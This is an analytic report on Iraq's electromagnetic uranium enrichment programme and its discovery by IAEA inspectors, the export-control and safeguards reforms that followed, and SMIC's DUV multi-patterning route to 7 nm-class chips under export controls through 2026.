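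From 1988 to 1990 German experts gave Ubeidy's centrifuge group extensive help. According to FAS, Jaffar's project avoided foreign assistance as a policy because the risk of exposure outweighed the likely benefit. Ubeidy's group accepted that risk and made steady progress with a technology that Iraq had considered beyond its abilities in 1981. Its goal was a plant of 1,000 machines making 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. When the war began, the group had one machine running successfully on a test stand, and Albright thinks a plant that could meet the goal was still a few years away.

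The two groups show what Iraq gained and lost by relying on itself. Jaffar's group was much closer to an industrial plant than Ubeidy's, and no supplier could stop it by refusing to sell, but it was committed to a method that would always need a great deal of labour and electricity. Ubeidy's group was on its way to a better machine, but it depended on foreigners whose governments could cut off their help if they learned of it.

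### What the programme produced

According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, a history based mainly on the inspectors' findings, Iraq declared that the experimental machines at Tuwaitha had produced 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2%, and the separators at Tarmiya about 685 grams at an average of 3%. Together these contain about 67 grams of uranium-235 (46 from Tuwaitha and 21 from Tarmiya), less than 0.3% of the 25 kg in a significant quantity.

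Sources disagree about the details, but none of the differences changes the result enough to matter. Albright gives the average at Tarmiya as 4%, which would raise the total to about 73 grams but still leave it below 0.3%. The Iraq Survey Group writes that Tarmiya was producing "micrograms" of enriched uranium when the programme ended, which is hard to reconcile with Iraq's declaration of hundreds of grams.

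Nearly all of the 67 grams was in low-enriched uranium, so the figure overstates Iraq's progress. Only 7.3 grams of the uranium from Tuwaitha was highly enriched. Its average enrichment was 24%, so it contained less than 2 grams of uranium-235. The highest enrichment Iraq reached was slightly over 40%, in a sample of about 0.06 grams.

All of the HEU came from one machine, in 1989. The machine could reach these enrichment levels only by producing minute quantities. Hamza said the purpose was to silence critics of Jaffar's programme, which was behind schedule. He is not always reliable, but the production records fit his account here, showing a sudden burst of HEU and then none for the rest of the programme. The IAEA (1997) found no indication that Iraq's own processes had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, including plutonium.

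In November 1990, the best month at Tarmiya and one of the best at Tuwaitha, the two sites together collected about 9 grams of uranium-235. At that rate they would have needed more than 200 years to collect 25 kg, and most of it would still have been in LEU. Iraq planned to install many more separators and could expect to improve them, so this rate doesn't predict when it would have had a bomb. Albright believes Iraq could have overcome the problems with enough time and money. But almost nine years after the enrichment office opened, electromagnetic separation had produced practically none of the material Iraq wanted.

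### What it cost

Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because they cover different things. Albright estimates that Iraq spent more than $1 billion on at least five enrichment methods. Davis and Kay estimate the value of the whole nuclear weapons programme between 1981 and 1991 at $5 billion to $10 billion, counting equipment and personnel. They believe it employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

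Differences in coverage do not fully explain the gap between the estimates. Davis and Kay estimate that the Tarmiya complex alone cost $2 to 3 billion, and FAS values the two EMIS plants at $4 to 8 billion. Albright's figure of "more than $1 billion" does not strictly contradict them, but it would be an odd way to describe spending on that scale. Davis and Kay were writing in 1992, a year after the first inspections, while Albright wrote later and could draw on more Iraqi documents and interviews. His figure is the safer minimum for enrichment, and the larger sums are best read as rough estimates of what such an effort was worth.

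The staff numbers are also uncertain. The Iraq Survey Group counts several thousand people in the nuclear programme when it ended, without separating scientists from other workers. Even by the lower figures, the programme was a very large commitment for a country that was fighting Iran until 1988. Iraq spent a good part of the money on hedging, paying for a second plant before the first one worked and for several other methods in case EMIS failed or needed LEU. The Manhattan Project hedged in the same way, but it made enough material for its first bombs in about three years.

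### The crash plan of 1990

In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered the diversion of safeguarded reactor fuel as the first step in a crash programme to build one weapon without waiting for the country's enrichment plants. France and the Soviet Union had supplied the fuel, which contained about 41 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. This was more than one and a half significant quantities, and about 600 times as much uranium-235 as Iraq's separators had collected.

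The plan was to extract the HEU from the fuel, enrich part of it further with a small group of centrifuges and have a weapon within six months. Hamza said the weapon designers also considered using the uranium without enriching it further. Most of it was in fuel that had been in a reactor, which made it radioactive and slow to process. The fresh fuel contained only about half a significant quantity.

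By December 1990 Iraq had installed equipment at Tuwaitha that it hoped would yield 26 kg of HEU within two to three months. It had not built the centrifuges for further enrichment or finished the weapon design. The IAEA judged in 1995 that the crash plan could have given Iraq enough material sooner than its own enrichment plants, if it had solved the technical problems. By mid-January 1991 the work was several months behind schedule. Bombing then severely damaged the building before Iraq had recovered any of the uranium. Iraqi officials planned to move a smaller version of the project to Tarmiya, but the IAEA began taking the fuel out of the country in November 1991.

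## 1991–1997: the discovery and how the controls were changed

The ceasefire after the Gulf War gave inspectors their first chance to look beyond the nuclear facilities Iraq had declared. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and the means of making it, and instructed the IAEA to carry out inspections on site. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had no such material. On 27 April it admitted that it had some, along with facilities the IAEA had not known about, but it did not declare its enrichment programmes until July.

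### The search for the magnets

The first team of 35 inspectors worked in Iraq from 14 to 22 May. Thorne (1992), a member of the IAEA group that ran the inspections, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that one of the team's first aims was to find a suspected centrifuge programme. At Tuwaitha the inspectors found that Iraq had emptied the suspicious buildings, wrecked some of them further after the bombing, and scattered rubble from elsewhere to cover the traces.

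Iraq had also stripped Tarmiya, which it said was a factory for electrical transformers. The site's power supply made that claim hard to believe. Davis and Kay describe a main hall of about 80 by 120 metres, flanked by some 130 one-megawatt transformers and fed from a 175-megawatt substation. The inspectors could rule out centrifuges and missiles, but they left without knowing what the hall was for.

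During the first inspection, an Iraqi defected and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Aerial photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs and moving them by truck. Accounts differ on where and when this happened. Thorne places it outside Tuwaitha just after the first team left, FAS places it at Tarmiya just before the team arrived, and Davis and Kay place it near both sites throughout May and early June. Veterans of the wartime American calutron programme then studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. The discs were the poles of the separators' magnets.

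David Kay led the second inspection, which began on 22 June. The next day his team went to a military site at Abu Gharaib. Iraqi officials refused to let them in, but they photographed crates through the fence. When the officials relented three days later, the site was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived without notice at another military compound, at Fallujah. Iraqi guards stopped them at the gate but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove 30 km around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed the magnets it was carrying. Iraqi security men shot at the photographers and searched them, but did not find the film. Iraq later assembled a different convoy and invited the inspectors to spend two days examining it.

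On 7 July, with the Security Council threatening tougher action, Iraq declared that it had worked on electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment. It also admitted having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. Inspectors found most of the equipment buried in the desert. Iraqi troops had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the iron was too thick.

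Iraq still denied any intention of building a weapon. In September Kay led another team into two buildings in central Baghdad and found design reports for a bomb, along with staff and purchasing records. Iraqi forces then held the team in a car park for four days. The inspectors eventually sent about 70,000 pages to Vienna. The papers they seized that month included the separators' monthly production reports, which later changed estimates of how close Iraq had come to a bomb.

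### Why nobody had recognised the plant

Davis and Kay call the failure to consider electromagnetic separation a major intelligence error, and blame independent experts and the IAEA as well as governments. During the war, allied analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of Iraqis carrying equipment out. This convinced the allies that the site mattered, so they heavily bombed it and the identical buildings at Ash Sharqat, destroying both plants without knowing what they were.

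Iraq had tried to hide Tarmiya's most obvious feature, its demand for electricity, by bringing power in through underground cables from a substation some distance away. The site had no security fence or air defences because the whole surrounding area was a closed military zone. According to FAS, the building for recovering uranium had three layers of filters to keep traces out of the air. Tarmiya was also using far less power than it was built to use. Only 8 of its 90 separators were installed, and those were often out of order, so it would have given off little of the heat that might have revealed a working plant.

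Iraq's purchases also revealed little. Its state electricity company ordered the iron magnet cores from European foundries as rough castings, with specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi workshops did the final machining. Davis and Kay leave open whether the sheer quantity of ordinary equipment Iraq bought should have alerted someone.

*Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer, 2001) cites unpublished US studies from the late 1970s, which concluded that a country could secretly use calutrons to turn low-enriched uranium (LEU) into highly enriched uranium (HEU). A 1982 Los Alamos report suggested that the method might appeal to a country with plenty of money, spare electricity and labour. It listed 20 countries that had researched calutrons, and Iraq was not among them. Most experts regarded the method as obsolete, but Thorne argues that they overlooked decades of progress in computers and particle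 accelerators, and that cost matters less to a weapons programme than to a commercial one.

Davis and Kay also think experts underestimated how much modern controls could improve the separators. The experts were wrong about what Iraq would attempt, but the production records support their doubts about the separators, which were slow and unreliable.

The IAEA's rules made it easier to miss the programme. Its inspectors checked the nuclear material that a state had declared, which took them to little more than a quarter of the Tuwaitha research centre. They visited twice a year while separators were running in other buildings there. The agency could demand a special inspection but had never done so, and no government had asked it to demand one in Iraq. Its directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services. Davis and Kay add that politics may have helped Iraq, since the United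 States favoured Iraq in its war with Iran and many at the IAEA resented Israel's attack on Osirak.

### The warning from CERN

The physicist André Gsponer says he worked out Iraq's plan in 1979, twelve years before the inspectors did. He was working at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, on an experiment with an unusually large magnet. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) recounts that an Iraqi engineer visited Klaus Freudenreich, the physicist in charge of the magnet, and asked for every detail of its construction. The engineer said he was interested in storing energy, but that would have required a superconducting magnet, which this one was not. He also said that Jaffar, who had worked with Freudenreich at CERN, had sent him.

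Freudenreich told Gsponer about the visit. Gsponer knew how the Americans had arranged their calutrons at Oak Ridge, and he noticed that each of the six gaps between the CERN magnet's iron wedges could hold a separation tank. The design also used very little steel. He concluded that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium electromagnetically. A 1995 newspaper article by Suren Erkman reports that Gsponer named Iraq in a 1980 paper on the technology, then stopped mentioning it in public after experts warned him of the danger to himself and his former colleagues.

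The visit is fairly well supported. The physicist in charge of the magnet confirmed it to Erkman but thought it unimportant because the information was already public. Hamza later said that Iraq had collected magnet design programs from CERN in the 1970s for electromagnetic separation. His claim calls for caution, but Albright also had Iraqi documents showing that work on related subjects began in that decade. Several CERN physicists reacted angrily to the article. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate, called Gsponer's stories of military use of CERN "pure invention". According to Gsponer, his critics disputed little of the substance.

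Gsponer probably guessed correctly what interested the engineer, but he claims too much when he says he discovered a decision. Iraq did not formally choose electromagnetic separation until late 1981, and it eventually used a different magnet design. One odd visit could justify an inquiry, but no one could have learned from it whether or where Iraq would build a plant.

Erkman and colleagues go further and suggest that Western governments knew about the programme and found it useful as a pretext for war, but they offer no direct evidence. The CIA's 1983 report suggests instead that the agency had missed the programme. The agency found no weapons programme in Iraq and expected any future bomb to come from a reactor.

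### How close Iraq was

Davis and Kay's article opens by stating that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Albright estimates that Iraq could have produced its first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium in 1992 at the earliest if it used low-enriched uranium, or in mid-1993 if it used natural uranium, but he thinks it would likely have taken at least another year or two.

| | Davis and Kay | Albright |
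|---|---|---|
| Time to a first bomb's worth | 18–30 months | 1992 with LEU or mid-1993 without, probably later |
| Tarmiya's yearly output if it worked as designed | 15–30 kg | about 13 kg from natural uranium |
| Performance in late 1990 | one separator at up to two-thirds of its design current, 15–25% of the time | about 5% of design output from all eight |

Counted from January 1991, Davis and Kay's range of 18 to 30 months runs from July 1992 to July 1993, which is close to Albright's two earliest dates. But Albright gives his as the dates Iraq could have met if nothing more went wrong. He took Iraq's own installation schedule, added the 6 to 12 months by which it was already late, and assumed that every separator would perform as designed. Davis and Kay do not show how they reached their range, and they concede that nobody knew whether Iraq could have made all 70 first-stage separators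 work.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "availability", which Iraqi officials told inspectors in 1991 was 35% for the larger experimental separators at Tuwaitha. The inspectors took this to mean that the machines ran at their design output 35% of the time, but the Iraqis meant the share of each run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected. According to the reports for November 1990, three machines began 26 runs that month, and only 14 of those runs collected any uranium. Availability was about 35%, but the machines produced only as much uranium as they would have made by running at full current for 19% of the month. For the whole of 1990, the equivalent of full-current operation was 15% of the time.

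Albright's figure for Tarmiya's yearly output follows from the design. At the planned current, and running 55% of the time, each first-stage separator would collect about 2,000 grams of uranium a month. If the feed was natural uranium, about 14 grams of that would be uranium-235. Seventy separators would collect almost 12 kg of uranium-235 in a year, enough for about 13 kg of weapon-grade uranium if the second stage lost none of it. If the separators never stopped, they would yield about 23 kg. Davis and Kay's upper figure of 30 kg would have required low-enriched uranium as feed or stronger beams than Iraq had planned.

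Davis and Kay report that Iraq had been adding about one separator a month. At that rate, installing the other 62 first-stage machines would have taken until early 1996. Iraq intended to go faster, but after six months of work it had not finished any of the next 17. FAS gives a shorter estimate of 6 to 18 months for the two separator buildings at Tarmiya to be able to start operating. They would then have needed more time to accumulate HEU.

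Albright's later dates are better supported, because he could compare what the Iraqis said with what their machines had produced. They suggest that Iraq would have had its first 15 kg from natural uranium in 1994 or 1995 at the earliest, and later if the faults persisted. He thinks Tarmiya might have produced only a few kilograms a year without improvements. Davis and Kay count 15 kg as enough for one bomb, but it is little more than half the amount needed for an IAEA significant quantity at that enrichment. These estimates exclude the crash plan to use reactor fuel, which could have given Iraq material sooner.

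### Closing the gap in the export lists

In 1978 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) published a "trigger list" of goods made specially for nuclear use. According to the NSG, much of Iraq's secret programme consisted of buying ordinary industrial goods that were not on the list and using them to build equipment that was on it. The controls covered even less of what electromagnetic separation required, because its main equipment had not been on the lists either.

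The group's 27 members responded in Warsaw in April 1992 by agreeing on export guidelines for "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and other industrial uses. A British minister summarized the guidelines in Parliament (Hansard, 1992). VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* counts some 65 items on the list. Exporting governments have to consider whether a buyer might use the goods for a nuclear explosive or in nuclear plants outside safeguards, but they can still approve sales for other purposes.

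Complete electromagnetic separators are now on the dual-use list if their total beam current is at least 50 milliamps. Each first-stage machine at Tarmiya was designed for 600 milliamps, and each second-stage machine for 100 to 200 milliamps, so a supplier would now need a licence to export any machine like the ones Iraq intended for production. But Iraq bought iron castings, pumps and power supplies and assembled the machines itself. Controls on components can make this harder, but a customs officer looking at a rough iron disc ordered by an electricity company would still have had to guess its purpose.

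The suppliers also began to require a state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities before it could buy goods on the trigger list. The guidelines published by the IAEA make exceptions for sales essential to the safe operation of an existing plant and for contracts signed on or before 3 April 1992. The new requirement was important for countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would have made no difference in Iraq, which had signed the treaty, accepted such safeguards and then evaded them.

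### Wider rights for inspectors

The reform of inspections took until 1997, when the IAEA published its *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*, a standard text that a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. The protocol shifts the focus of inspections from the nuclear material a state has declared to everything it would need for a secret programme.

The *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other European states contains the standard obligations. A government must report its nuclear fuel research even when no nuclear material is involved. It must provide a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including the contents if the building's use does not make them obvious. It must also give the location and scale of certain kinds of manufacturing. The list of these in the *1998 Protocol Addl to Safeguards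 Agreement Annexes* includes the manufacture or assembly of electromagnetic isotope separators, as well as centrifuges, diffusion barriers and laser systems.

Inspectors can then ask to visit. They normally have to give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can take samples of dust, soil or water to look for traces of uranium.

These rules would have made Tuwaitha a much worse place to hide separators. Iraq could have lied about the buildings, but it would have had to describe each one to inspectors who could ask to go inside, and enriched uranium is hard to clean away completely. Tarmiya would have been a harder case, because Iraq had declared no nuclear activity there. Inspectors would have needed a reason to go, most likely from satellite images or a defector, as in 1991. They would have had these powers only if Iraq had agreed to a protocol,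 which no state has to do. Even then, they would have had fewer powers than Resolution 687 gave them.

### Why later programmes chose centrifuges

No state since Iraq is publicly known to have based a weapons programme on electromagnetic separation. Iran, Libya and North Korea turned to centrifuges. Iran and Libya obtained designs and parts from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's own enrichment programme.

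The 1992 controls do not explain why Pakistan and Iran pursued centrifuges rather than electromagnetic separation. Pakistan chose centrifuges in the 1970s, and Iran began buying centrifuge technology from Khan's network in 1987. The equipment for electromagnetic separation was still largely uncontrolled then, so if easy access to equipment had been the deciding factor, both countries had more reason to choose that method than any state has had since.

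Controls on centrifuge equipment were already in place, but Davis and Kay found that Iraq had easily acquired controlled goods from Western suppliers, including maraging steel (a very strong steel used for rotors) and machines for shaping it. It had also imported enough aluminium tube for the casings of 2,500 centrifuges. Some of the machine tools came with fittings that only a centrifuge maker would need.

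A centrifuge plant also uses far less electricity than an electromagnetic plant and needs fewer people to run it. Davis and Kay note that a cascade of 1,000 centrifuges, which they thought could supply several bombs a year, is fairly easy to hide. Iraq had rejected centrifuges as too difficult in 1981, but it made good progress on them once it had German help. A state that could find someone to sell it centrifuges had little reason to build calutrons.

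The later record is therefore poor evidence that the controls on electromagnetic separation worked. It fits better with the explanation that centrifuges were superior and determined buyers could get them. The controls may still have discouraged states that had no centrifuge supplier, and after 1991 a state using the method could no longer count on experts to dismiss it.

Electromagnetic separation could still be useful to a state that had LEU. Albright estimates that Iraq, with a secret or diverted stock of LEU, could have made enough HEU for about one weapon a year using a third of the separators planned for Tarmiya. He thinks inspectors would have struggled to find a carefully planned plant of that size.

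## 2019–2026: printing finer chips without EUV

Until late 2020 Huawei relied on TSMC to make its best chips. According to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a SemiAnalysis study by Ahmad and Wagner (2026), Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process, and Huawei and Apple were the first two customers for the 5 nm process that followed. US export controls then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it turned to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. SMIC could not buy EUV machines, because the Netherlands had barred ASML from selling them to China since 2019, but SMIC already had DUV machines and could buy more.

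SMIC therefore took up a method that the leading manufacturers were moving away from. TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips using only DUV machines and introduced EUV in a later version. Iraq had also returned to an older method, but calutrons had fallen out of use decades earlier, whereas chipmakers everywhere still print most of a chip's layers with DUV. SMIC used the same kind of machine but had to push it beyond what it was designed to do.

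### What one exposure can print

Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, which limits how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Engineers estimate the limit with a short formula:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The smallest feature is the width of one line in a row of evenly spaced lines. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus onto the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but immersion machines put water under the lens, which raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the angle of the lighting and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but not below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines in a single exposure.

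Factories usually work a little above that minimum. The table uses a k1 of 0.28 and also gives the pitch, which is the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, or twice the smallest feature.

| | DUV immersion | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Smallest feature at k1 = 0.28 | 40 nm | 11 nm |
| Pitch at k1 = 0.28 | 80 nm | 23 nm |
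| Pitch at the minimum k1 of 0.25 | 71 nm | 20 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength fourteen times shorter than DUV light, but it prints features only three and a half times smaller. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so ASML has to focus it with mirrors instead of lenses, and the mirrors have a much lower numerical aperture than DUV lenses.

The 80 nm pitch for DUV agrees with Ahmad and Wagner's measurements from their teardown of a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process, N+3. The finest wiring SMIC could print in a single exposure had a pitch of 80 to 82 nm. The chip's transistors and lowest wires were packed more than twice as tightly, so SMIC must have used multi-patterning for them.

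### Dividing a printed pattern

The most direct form of multi-patterning is to print half the lines with one mask (the plate that carries the pattern) and the other half in the gaps with a second. The second set of lines has to fit between the first with an error of no more than a few nanometres. For its finest layers SMIC appears to use another form, in which a thin film creates the extra lines. Ahmad and Wagner worked out how this applies to the fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current in a modern transistor. The process runs roughly as follows:

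1. The factory prints a row of temporary ridges with a pitch of 128 nm.
2. It coats the wafer with a thin film of even thickness.
3. It etches straight down until the film remains only on the two sides of each ridge.
4. It removes the ridges and leaves the film standing. Each ridge has now produced two thin walls, so the pitch is 64 nm.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, using the walls as the new ridges. The pitch is now 32 nm.
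6. It etches the silicon between the walls to form fins, and uses further masks to remove the fins it does not want.

If the factory stops after step 4, it has done double patterning. Step 5 turns this into quadruple patterning.

The 128 nm figure is inferred from electron-microscope images of the finished chip. A more complicated pattern, alternating between pitches of 120 and 110 nm, could also have produced the fins in the processor cores. Ahmad and Wagner consider a regular 128 nm pattern more likely because it also fits the fins in the chip's built-in memory.

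The same reasoning applies to the wiring above the transistors. The last column of the table shows the measured pitch multiplied by the factor by which SMIC probably divided the printed pattern.

| Layer of the N+3 chip | Measured pitch | Divided by | Printed pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | about 32 nm | 4 | 128 nm |
| Lowest wires | 32.5 nm | 4 | 130 nm |
| Second layer of wires | 38 nm | 2 | 76 nm |
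| Third layer of wires | 40 nm | 2 | 80 nm |
| Fifth to seventh layers | 80–82 nm | 1 | 80–82 nm |

Double patterning would not have been enough for the lowest wires, because it would have required SMIC to print them at a pitch of 65 nm, below the 71 nm minimum for a DUV immersion machine. The lowest wires in TSMC's comparable N6 process have a pitch of about 40 nm, so that process does not need quadruple patterning.

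### What the extra steps cost

The film produces only long parallel lines, which the factory has to cut to make a circuit. Each set of cuts needs its own mask and exposure. The factory also has to align the cuts with the lines, which the film places automatically. At a 32 nm pitch, a cut misplaced by several nanometres can damage the neighbouring line or cut only partway through the intended one.

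Small errors in the film or the first ridges also carry through to the final pattern. The lowest wires on the N+3 chip alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which Ahmad and Wagner read as a sign of quadruple patterning. Narrower wires have higher resistance, so designers have to allow for the variation.

Multi-patterning also slows production. A lithography machine that exposes a layer three times can process only a third as many wafers for that layer. Each wafer spends longer in the machines that deposit and etch films, so the factory needs more of these machines to maintain its output.

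Losses from defects also compound. If each added step ruined 1% of the chips, twenty added steps would ruin about 18%. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* cites Intel's troubled 10 nm process as proof of how expensive and sensitive to yield DUV multi-patterning can be. Intel had far more experience than SMIC and could buy any equipment it wanted, yet the process reached the market years late.

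SMIC's yield is uncertain. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, from December 2026, reports that unnamed industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with older machines at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. The article does not specify a chip or process, and a yield figure is hard to interpret without the chip's size because large chips fail more often than small ones. Teardowns cannot measure yield because they examine chips that passed their tests.

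If the 40% figure is roughly right, SMIC has to process twice as many wafers as a manufacturer with normal yields to get the same number of working chips.

### SMIC's N+1, N+2 and N+3

SMIC calls its advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that N+1 chips were already on sale. N+2 became much better known in 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone. The research firm TechInsights took the phone's processor apart and found that SMIC had made it with a 7 nm process.

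The result surprised many people who had expected export controls to keep Huawei out of high-end phones. But the new processor, on sale in 2023, used a less advanced process than Huawei's previous flagship, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made on its 5 nm process in 2020. Huawei used the new chip's process, N+2, for two more generations of phone chips.

N+3 arrived in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner measured the distance between neighbouring gates (the parts that switch transistors on and off) and the height of a standard cell (the basic block of logic circuits). These two dimensions largely determine how tightly a designer can pack transistors. Both were 9.5% smaller than in N+2, which shrinks the area of a cell by about 18%. Huawei kept the chip at nearly the same size, about 140 mm², and used the space saved for another processor core, more graphics units and larger caches.

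They also took apart a MediaTek chip for cheap phones to compare N+3 with a Taiwanese process. TSMC had made the chip with N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process that adds EUV. They calculated transistor density from the sizes of two common circuits, giving 60% of the weight to a simple logic gate and 40% to a circuit that stores one bit. By this measure, N+3 had 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) and N6 had 107.7.

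SMIC therefore slightly exceeded the density of a process that uses EUV, partly through quadruple patterning and partly through more compact cells. For example, N+3 places a gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, whereas N6 places it to one side. However, density is only one measure of a process, and it doesn't show how much each chip cost to make.

The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier and lags further behind in power efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner report that one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, which is more than five times as much work per watt.

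This gap reflects Apple's better core designs as well as Huawei's lack of EUV. Comparing Huawei's chip with Apple's M1, a 2020 chip made with TSMC's 5 nm process, helps to separate the two. The M1's fast core does 57% more integer work than Huawei's at similar power. It does 35% more work per clock cycle and completes about 16% more cycles per second. Work per cycle depends mainly on core design, although a denser process makes room for a larger core. The process contributes more directly to the higher clock speed at similar power. So even a perfect copy of TSMC's 5 nm process would have closed only part of the gap.

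The results are similar for AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950 contains two N+3 logic dies of about 400 mm² each. Their total area is about the same as that of the single logic die in Nvidia's H100, which is made with EUV, but they deliver roughly half its arithmetic performance at 8-bit precision.

### Why some call it 5 nm

Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Huawei announces 5nm*, credited Huawei with reaching 5 nm in June 2025 but questioned whether this was equivalent to Western 5 nm. Epoch AI describes N+3 as a 7 nm process in one place and lists it among "5–7 nm" processes in another. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, calls N+3 7 nm-class, as do Ahmad and Wagner.

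The disagreement is possible because no dimension of the chip has to measure 5 or 7 nm. The pitch of the lowest wires, taken alone, can make N+3 seem more advanced than it is. At 32.5 nm, it is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which Intel makes with its more advanced 18A process. Intel moved the power supply to the back of its chip, so it no longer needs such tight wiring at the front.

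Density is a better basis for the label, and by density N+3 belongs with the 7 nm processes. At 113.4 MTr/mm², it is 5% denser than TSMC's N6 but about 18% less dense than TSMC's N5, which Ahmad and Wagner put at around 138 MTr/mm².

The node label affects forecasts of when Huawei could catch up with the West. Hutcheson calculated that it could do so by 2031 if it kept gaining a quarter of a year with each new node. If Huawei was still at 7 nm in 2025, the starting point for that calculation was one node too advanced.

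### How much further DUV can go

Ahmad and Wagner also estimate what SMIC might achieve with two more generations. For N+4, they assume that SMIC reduces the gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm and the cell height from 228 to 198 nm. A cell's area is proportional to their product, so density would rise by a factor of (57 × 228) ÷ (54 × 198), or about 1.22. For N+5, they assume a gate pitch of 53 nm and a cell height of 170 nm.

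| Process | Gate pitch × cell height | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3, measured | 57 × 228 nm | 113.4 |
| TSMC N6, measured | 57 × 240 nm | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+4, projected | 54 × 198 nm | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5, projected | 53 × 170 nm | 163.6 |
| TSMC N3P, according to Epoch AI | – | about 224 |

Both projections depend on difficult changes. N+4 would probably require SMIC to use quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer and leave less space between the two kinds of transistor in each cell. Each change is plausible alone, but Ahmad and Wagner expect the combination to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. N+5 would require SMIC to move the power supply to the back of the wafer, which involves thinning the wafer and aligning new connections with transistors on the other side.

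Even N+5 would have 73% of the density of N3P, the process Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold lead through 2030 as it introduces newer processes. SMIC's N+3 has about half the density of N3P. If it also has half the normal yield, an N+3 wafer gives about a quarter as many working transistors as an N3P wafer with normal yield.

Some analysts doubt that SMIC can take even the next step. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Huawei's newest phone processor, launched in October 2026, gives his view some support. It is made of two stacked dies. According to the Russian-language article *Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы* (2026), an analysis of die images suggested that SMIC made the logic die with N+3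 and the memory die with the older N+2. Huawei had gained density by stacking instead of waiting for N+4. SMIC may still be developing N+4, but a year after N+3 reached the market, N+4 had not appeared in Huawei's most advanced phone.

### The machines SMIC still imports

SMIC's method avoids EUV but uses many DUV machines, and most of those in China come from ASML. The governments that control EUV can therefore also restrict this route.

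In 2023 the Netherlands extended its export controls to the most advanced DUV machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Dutch officials revoked ASML's licence to export two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, to China. It calls them EUV machines, but both are DUV immersion machines. It also lists the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i as blocked, which overstates the restrictions. TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025) summarises a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, which found that controls on less advanced immersion machines applied only to specific buyers, so most Chinese companies could still buy them.

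Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. According to the Washington report, about 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Many of these machines make ordinary chips for cars and household electronics, so the total is a poor measure of China's capacity for AI chips. Still, controls on the newest models left Chinese companies plenty of others to buy.

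Controls that name particular companies also become less effective when know-how spreads. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another large chipmaker. If Hua Hong can make advanced chips with machines it bought for other purposes, a ban aimed at SMIC will no longer be enough.

The Washington report says that ASML also has to service the machines after delivery, usually about every six months. The report's sources expected China's immersion machines to deteriorate sharply within a year without servicing. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) similarly estimates that yields would fall after 12 to 18 months. No government has yet cut off servicing across China, so both timelines are predictions.

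The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would stop suppliers from selling most DUV machines to China and from servicing machines already there. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules according to IO+, or eight months according to Hindustan Times. After that, the United States could act alone. The Dutch government has called the bill's reach beyond American territory "unacceptable". As of early December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

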